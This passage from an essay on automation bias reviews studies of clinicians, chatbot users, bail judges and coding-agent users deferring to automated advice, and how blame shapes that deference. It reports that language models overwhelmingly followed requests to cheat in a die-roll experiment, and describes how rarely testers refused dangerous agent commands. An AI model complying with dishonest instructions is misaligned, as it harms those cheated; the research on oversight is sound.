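Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed these and later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained the errors mainly in terms of attention. When someone has several tasks at once, the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Because the system is usually right, looking away from it usually does no harm, and the longer it runs without a problem, the more reason the person has to look away.

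A person may never look at the information that contradicts the system, or may look at it without taking it in. The second possibility would help explain the pilots' false memories. It also means that an employer cannot prove someone checked a recommendation just by showing that they opened the file.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, that working in a team does not remove the bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If they are right, telling a busy nurse to stay alert will do little unless the hospital also reduces the nurse's competing work.

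### Doctors given wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded the following shares of mammograms correctly:

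| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave mammograms the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

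These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI rather than how they work with a real product. The radiologists also saw a suggestion every time, so the results don't show how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly without one.

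A smaller study at the University of Nottingham did compare how people read mammograms with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms alone, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. Of the 60 cases in the final analysis, 14 were cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader detected 71% of these alone but 39% with the tool. But when the tool flagged something harmless, readers often dismissed it, and they did better on those cases than they had alone.

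Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47, while detection fell by 32 percentage points. The readers may have looked at most of the same tissue but interpreted it differently, which fits the second half of the attention account better than the first. With only ten readers, though, this evidence is only suggestive.

Very experienced doctors were less swayed by an AI's false alarms than inexperienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine doctors reading brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

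*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Since the score covers all six cases, the loss on the three with errors was probably larger. The course did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, though it may have reduced their effect, which the trial could not measure because it had no untrained group.

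Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, got a more encouraging result. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answers with sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

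These physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The 35% figure is rough because it is based on only 48 decisions.

The rate of harm can also be very low. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments of lung tissue with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them and misled the pathologist in 12 of those. Some of the other 108 may be cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so we cannot conclude that they caught 90% of the errors. But 12 harmful errors in more than 5,000 assessments is a much lower rate than in the mammography results, and patients benefit from a system that makes few errors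 even when doctors are poor at catching them.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast this with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but keeps control of the problem. They also add "System 3", meaning reasoning that happens outside the brain, to psychology's distinction between fast intuition and slow deliberation.

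Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

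In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot used it on a little over half of the puzzles. Those who used it followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time, so they had little success in telling the two apart. Participants with access were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

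The third experiment tried to make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that they rejected from 20% to 42%. The share of puzzles that participants solved in the two experiments was as follows, including those on which they chose not to use the chatbot:

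| | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped in every column, but they do not seem to have made wrong advice harmless. The paid group still scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none, and the unpaid group scored about 12 points lower. The difference between these two drops may be due to chance, because the "no chatbot" figures come from a single puzzle per person.

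The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the share of puzzles solved when it was wrong fell from 20% to 12%. Those people had chosen to use it, and may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

The headline figure of 80% exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of on their own, and more than half of the answers were wrong in the group without a chatbot, so some participants would have made the same mistake unaided. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. The puzzles are also artificial, and wrong answers harm nobody. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be sensible where a system is more accurate. Their participants had much less reason to defer because the chatbot was right only half the time, but in the first experiment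 they received no feedback that would have shown them this.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents make an unusually large number of human-in-the-loop decisions, because an agent may ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

Most commands are harmless, so people can approve most of them without being careless, and their response to a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

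Anthropic was testing an automated classifier that would replace most of these requests, and it blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers had approved 800 of those. They refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than those it caught (about 15%).

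The company had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier was the better safeguard. The testers also were not working on their own projects, where a deleted database would have mattered to them. But many real users also seem tired of the requests, since 62% have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and people see fewer plans. They may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found an error. Still, the contrast suggests that how well people catch errors depends a lot on what the organisation asks them to review and how often.

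### People who reject good advice

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015. They asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to bet on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the algorithm work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also warns of this tendency.

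The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster after seeing its record, while someone who reviews recommendations at work may never find out which ones were wrong. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A deployer could see this as a reason to give staff real influence over decisions, or as an easy way to get them to accept the system.

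In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in government. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. People may also defer too much to experts, so this result does not show that participants would have caught the algorithm's errors.

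In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, a pattern called *selective adherence*. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, selective adherence could return as memory of the scandal fades. For some people, a reviewer who adheres selectively would be worse than an inattentive one, because the reviewer would correct the system's errors for one group and leave them uncorrected for another.

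### When a person and a system do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. They measured differences as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

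When people outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. In tasks that required a decision, combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They seemed to outperform both in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but there were too few of those experiments to be sure.

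Most of the experiments predate today's language models, but later trials with doctors have had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses but did not show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

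This weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, because organisations mostly want to use systems that outperform their staff, and a human reviewer is least likely to improve those systems. A reviewer might still be worth having if they catch rare, disastrous errors while introducing many trivial ones, since average accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

### What the arrangement lets a person do

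Some reviewers fail to catch errors because the process gives them little to contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how often a program queries a person and whether the person's answers can change the result. It models the person as an *oracle*, a term from computability theory (the mathematical study of what programs can compute) for a black box that a program can query for an answer.

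- In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the system proceed or stop it. They cannot change what it produces.
- In *endpoint action*, the system does its work and then asks the person one question, and their answer is the final result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction*, the system and the person take turns, and each answer can affect what the system does next. This is a Turing reduction.

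A satnav that offers a driver one route to accept or refuse is an example of trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, that is endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver helps decide where to stop, when to leave and what kind of road to take. To tell these apart, Chiodo and colleagues count only questions whose answers can affect the outcome, because a system might ask a person 20 questions and ignore the answers.

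Trivial monitoring, in which a person can only stop a process, is arguably especially vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop it, because the person is otherwise passive. The difference between approving an agent's commands and approving its plans fits this prediction, though nobody designed the comparison to test it. One advantage of trivial monitoring is that the person only has to recognise that something is wrong, whereas correcting the output requires being able to do the original task.

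The emergency nurse in the earlier triage example could change the program's ranking, so that was endpoint action. But with two minutes for each patient, the nurse might have been able to do little more than approve it. The classification describes what the process permits, not what a tired person can manage. Chiodo and colleagues cover that separately in a list of five ways oversight can fail: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one of the five is the person's own failure, and even that includes stress and overload, which an employer can cause.

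One argument for involved interaction where safety matters is that the person has more influence and can see more of how the system reached its result. But such interaction also makes it harder to say who was responsible for what. If a doctor and a program exchange ten messages before settling on a diagnosis, one of the doctor's questions may have caused the program's error, and one of the program's answers may have prompted the doctor's. When a person only presses "approve", it is easy to identify who approved the result, but that person may have contributed almost nothing to it.

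### Tested remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. They call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when the system simply explained its advice. But participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard.

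Making a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation can also make people too stubborn. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared judging before and after seeing an AI's advice in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first probably improves average accuracy less than its advocates hope, but it does leave evidence of what the person thought before the system could influence them.

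Explanations don't always help people catch a system's errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Citations can mislead even people who check the evidence, as a careful person should. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rated whether the system's sources supported its answer. When the physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

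Warning people about particular recommendations looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The method requires running three more models for every case, and it would fail if they shared ChatGPT's mistakes. If a physician rejects a recommendation only because of the traffic light, the other models have caught the error and the physician is still deferring to an automated system.

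Paying people and giving them immediate feedback helped them catch errors in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but this works only if someone already knows the right answer. Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, which may make some people check more carefully and others only more cautious.

Nearly all of these remedies take time. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues scored higher on patient care but took longer. The mammography readers in Nottingham needed 34 seconds for a case with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for a case with none. A deployer that bought a system to save labour has a reason to avoid this extra time, and the decision-maker usually cannot choose to take it on alone.

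### Blame for errors that most people would miss

The experiments make it doubtful, for some tasks, that a competent person with enough time, information and authority would catch a system's error. People who hold the final decision-maker responsible assume that such a person would. The very experienced radiologists had the authority to choose another grade, but they still followed the wrong suggestion more than half the time. Skitka's students even knew that their aid could be wrong and that the other instruments could not.

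Under the substitution test applied to the driver in Tempe, it is hard to blame someone for an error that most of their peers would also have made. About 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a programmer who did the same at the end of a long session would not have been unusually careless. The test can be too lenient, since a whole profession may have bad habits. But a bad habit that appears within one session, in people who knew they were being evaluated, probably has more to do with the task than with their character.

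The evidence is much less helpful to a lawyer who files a brief without opening any of the cases it cites. The lawyer decided not to check, and people can control that decision far more easily than their attention. Shaw and Nave's results also give some support to the argument from incentives. If a small payment and prompt feedback can double the rate at which people reject wrong answers, people could have avoided some of the original errors with more effort. The experiment does not separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

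The final-decider view is strongest when checking is a specific act a person can choose to do, such as looking up a citation, and weakest when the job is to stay alert through a long run of correct recommendations. Decisions like those of the physicians in Chanda's study, who caught many errors and missed many others, fall between the two. In such cases, one missed error is poor evidence of negligence, though a reviewer who does much worse than colleagues with the same workload may well be at fault.

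The deployer is better placed than the decision-maker to know how often errors get through. If a system made 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers caught them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would catch about seven. A deployer can measure the rate at which its own reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors into their work, as Anthropic's vendor did, provided that it removes them before they can hurt anyone. A deployer that presents human review as a safeguard without measuring that rate should bear much of the blame for the errors its reviewers miss.

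## Deferring to avoid blame

Inattention and misplaced trust explain many of the errors in these experiments. But a person can also notice that a recommendation is probably wrong and follow it anyway, because they expect to be blamed less for a mistake that the system also made. A radiologist who misses a tumour can blame the software if it missed the tumour too, but has to explain why they dismissed the warning if the software flagged it.

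### Trust and cover

A person may follow an automated recommendation because they trust the system to be right more often than they are, or because they expect less blame if things go badly. The approval looks the same either way, but the two motives lead to different behaviour. Trust should depend on how accurate the system is, not on who is watching. People who want to avoid blame will follow more recommendations when somebody can punish their mistakes, and will sometimes follow one they believe is wrong.

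The motive also affects how much blame a person deserves. A caseworker who trusts a bad system may not have known that the recommendation was wrong. It is harder to excuse a caseworker who doubts the recommendation but approves it to protect themselves, because they have both knowledge and control. The employer shares the blame if it punishes staff only for overriding recommendations.

A made-up example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, and any error causes the decision-maker a loss of 1, perhaps in regret and extra work. Blame adds 0.2 if they followed the recommendation and 2 if they overrode it, so the total loss from an error is 1.2 after following and 3 after overriding. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, the average loss is 1.2*p* from following and 3(1 − *p*) from overriding. Following has the lower average loss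 whenever *p* is below 3/4.2, or about 71%.

Without blame, the limit would be 50%. Between 50% and 71%, the decision-maker therefore follows advice that they think is probably wrong. At 60%, for instance, the expected loss is 0.72 from following the advice and 1.2 from overriding it, even though following leads to an error six times in ten and overriding only four.

The distortion comes from the difference between the two amounts of blame, not their size. If blame added 2 in both cases, the limit would be 3/6, or 50% again.

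A small change in blame can change whether a doctor defers. On the clear scans from the earlier example, the program is wrong in 49 of its 68 disagreements with the doctor, or about 72%, which is just enough for the doctor to override it. If the blame for a wrong override rose from 2 to 2.2, the limit for overriding would rise to about 73%, and a doctor who minimised personal blame would defer every time. This would lead to 49 errors on those scans instead of 19.

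Some deployers penalise every override, including correct ones. If each override carried an extra penalty of 1.2, the decision-maker would gain nothing by overriding a recommendation they knew was wrong. naviHealth's targets for matching the projected length of stay were a weaker penalty of this kind, because they applied to a coordinator's whole list of patients rather than to each decision.

The numbers are invented, and the example ignores conscience, which presumably leads many people to accept some blame to spare a patient harm. Experiments give a better idea of how often people protect themselves instead.

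### Delegating an unfair choice

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people hand over a decision to escape punishment for it. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could give everyone five points, or give nine each to A and B and one each to the two receivers. In some versions of the game, A could also leave the choice to B, who could not refuse. In versions with punishment, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

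When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took an average of 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 17% of them delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when receivers could.

This is good evidence that people delegate to avoid blame, because B knew nothing that A did not and A had no reason to trust B's judgement. When punishment was possible, A also did better by delegating, ending up with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 after choosing the fair split and 4.73 after choosing the unfair one. In a version that lasted ten rounds, the share of players who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

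In another version, which is closer to automated decisions, A could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. If it did, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly. Using the die therefore reduced A's punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did, perhaps because there was nobody else to punish. Like the die, a recommendation system cannot lose points, but, as with a person, people have more reason to expect good choices from it than from a die.

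Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that delegating a decision shifted blame even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Participants punished that intermediary more than when the first player had made the unfair choice directly, but not when the intermediary could only start a random draw. A nominal choice was apparently enough to attract blame, so a reviewer who has a button to press but no real alternative may also be blamed.

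### Sharing a choice with a computer

In those games, one person gave the whole decision away. A human-in-the-loop decision is more like a shared one, since nothing happens unless the person approves. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, studied shared decisions with 399 participants in Jena, Germany. Deciders chose between an equal split, with five units of money for each player, and an unequal split, with six for the decider and one for the recipient. Some people decided alone. Others shared the decision with another person or a computer, and the unequal split took effect only if both deciders chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions.

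Deciders rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person felt about 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt about two points less responsible than those who shared it with a person, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither feelings of guilt nor the share who chose the unequal split differed significantly between the three groups.

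So the study does not show that a computer is a better excuse than a colleague, or that sharing the decision with either made people behave worse. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in an earlier conference abstract, which may refer to the difference between deciding alone and sharing the decision. The computer was unusually transparent, since participants knew how often it would choose each option. The experiment did not test a system that nobody can explain, which may offer a better excuse.

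Using a machine can also look bad in itself. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl in which people had to delegate a decision that affected somebody else, either to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved before. Only about 27% chose the algorithm. Impartial observers could then reward or punish them, and gave larger rewards for delegating to a person, whatever the outcome.

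Some people will accept an inconvenience to involve an AI system. In an experiment described by the NYU Engelberg Center, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less. People who already meant to give little may have been more likely to choose the chatbot, so the result does not show that using it made them less generous.

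### Asking for the result and not the wrongdoing

People also want to avoid blaming themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a chance to cheat when nobody could catch them individually. Participants privately observed ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so a six was worth six cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. The share who were honest depended on how they instructed the program:

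| How the participant reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A person can turn a dial towards profit without ever mentioning a false report, whereas a person who writes the rules has to tell the program to report a one as a six. The 15% figure may exaggerate the difference, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the results were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

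Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often. But language models overwhelmingly followed requests to cheat fully, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

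These participants were instructing a program rather than deciding whether to accept its advice, so they were more like deployers than decision-makers. A manager who tells a program to minimise days of nursing care never has to tell anyone to refuse care to a patient who needs it. If the program replaces staff who might have objected, the manager also loses the people most likely to point out what the instruction means in practice.

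### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Laboratory games involve small sums and strangers, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines real decisions in about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and sometimes mentioned whether a scoring system rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. In June 2011, a new law made release without money the recommended outcome for everyone rated low or moderate risk, while the scoring system stayed the same.

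Judges already had the risk level, so the recommendation should have made little difference if they cared only about predicting what defendants would do. Albright proposes that it also changed the consequences judges would face for a mistake. The public can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release gives the judge something to cite in defense if the decision goes wrong.

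The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had presumably been ignoring, so this requirement may explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from a "low" rating.

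The evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions is therefore strong, but it is less clear that judges were trying to avoid blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it because they took it as a statement of what the law required. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do. Albright's direct evidence about motives is anecdotal, such as reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

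Even if the judges did want protection from blame, the result was not necessarily bad. They may have been too harsh before, because only their lenient mistakes could embarrass them. If so, a recommendation to release would have partly corrected that bias. Whether protection from blame makes decisions better or worse depends on which errors people were already afraid of making.

A recommendation to detain can add to that fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial changed little. Judges' trust in an algorithm is unlikely to change around elections, so this fits blame avoidance better than the Kentucky results do. But judges may just become harsher before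 elections and would then have detained more of these defendants without any recommendation.

### Overseers with a single option

The design of a system can also affect whether people feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. On each of ten flights the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. On the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash.

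Participants with a single option felt less responsible than every other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group may have felt less responsible partly because they had fewer crashes to feel responsible for. They made better decisions on the first nine flights because the AI system left them only the correct action.

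All four groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so participants with one option, who rated their own responsibility lower, did not blame the developer more. The results for the AI system are unclear because the abstract reports no change, but the analysis reports a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but participants with two options still felt responsible, which suggests that the feeling depends more on having a choice than on having control. A deployer could exploit this by adding a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy legal requirements. They also found that limiting people to four or two options did not improve their decisions. Only removing the choice did, which calls into question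 the purpose of involving a person.

### How observers assign blame

Following a recommendation protects a person from blame only if other people accept the excuse. In experiments from 2020, participants judged accidents involving cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

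A person who wrongly overrides a machine gets most of the blame, because only the person made a mistake. If the person instead lets the machine's mistake through, others blame both, but they blame the machine less than the person might hope. Rafaela Vasquez was in this second position in 2018, when the Uber self-driving test car she was supervising hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Mock jurors have judged radiologists in a similar way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered a malpractice case. They saw a radiologist who missed an abnormality as more culpable if an AI system had detected it. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, said that missing an abnormality the AI had detected could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without AI. According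 to Penn State, mock jurors were also less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had agreed with the radiologist than if it had disagreed.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense because a radiologist has good reason to dismiss warnings from a system that often raises false alarms. A developer that does not publish error rates therefore makes it harder for doctors to defend a reasonable override.

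The way radiologists work with AI also affects how often jurors blame them. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up study in which the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading gives radiologists some protection from blame even when they don't defer to the AI, but it takes time that the AI was supposed to save.

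### Doctors who follow or reject a dose

Rejecting an AI recommendation can also mean departing from normal medical practice, and jurors might be objecting to that instead. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) separated these possibilities with a scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. A nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

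Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while lay juries usually decide such cases in the United States. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning that the decision seemed more reasonable:

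| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, following that advice raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose they gave. All the other differences in the table are in the same direction, although two are small enough to be chance: those for German physicians judging the standard dose and for German adults judging the unusual dose.

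The advantage among US adults had fallen to 0.42 points by 2023. This may reflect changing attitudes to AI or differences between the two samples. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern was the same, but the protection from blame was only about a third as large.

When an AI gives unusual advice, a physician has no clearly safe option, because they must depart from either standard care or the AI's recommendation. Participants in the 2020 study slightly preferred physicians who accepted such advice, and in the later study there was no significant difference in any group. When the AI recommends standard care, accepting is clearly safer. A physician with good reason to think the patient needs something else would have to go against both the AI and normal practice, and every group rated that decision lowest.

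Some extra blame for overriding the system is fair when the system is more accurate than the physician, but the amount should depend on how accurate the system is and why the physician disagreed. The participants read a short scenario about one system, which the hospital used routinely. Their responses cannot show how jurors would react after hearing experts argue over the system's accuracy and the physician's reasons.

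The juror studies support the assumption in the invented example that people blame a wrong override more than a wrong approval, but not a gap as wide as ten to one. They measure only how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred, while a real doctor also has to weigh how likely the harm is.

### Blame for the nurse and the hospital

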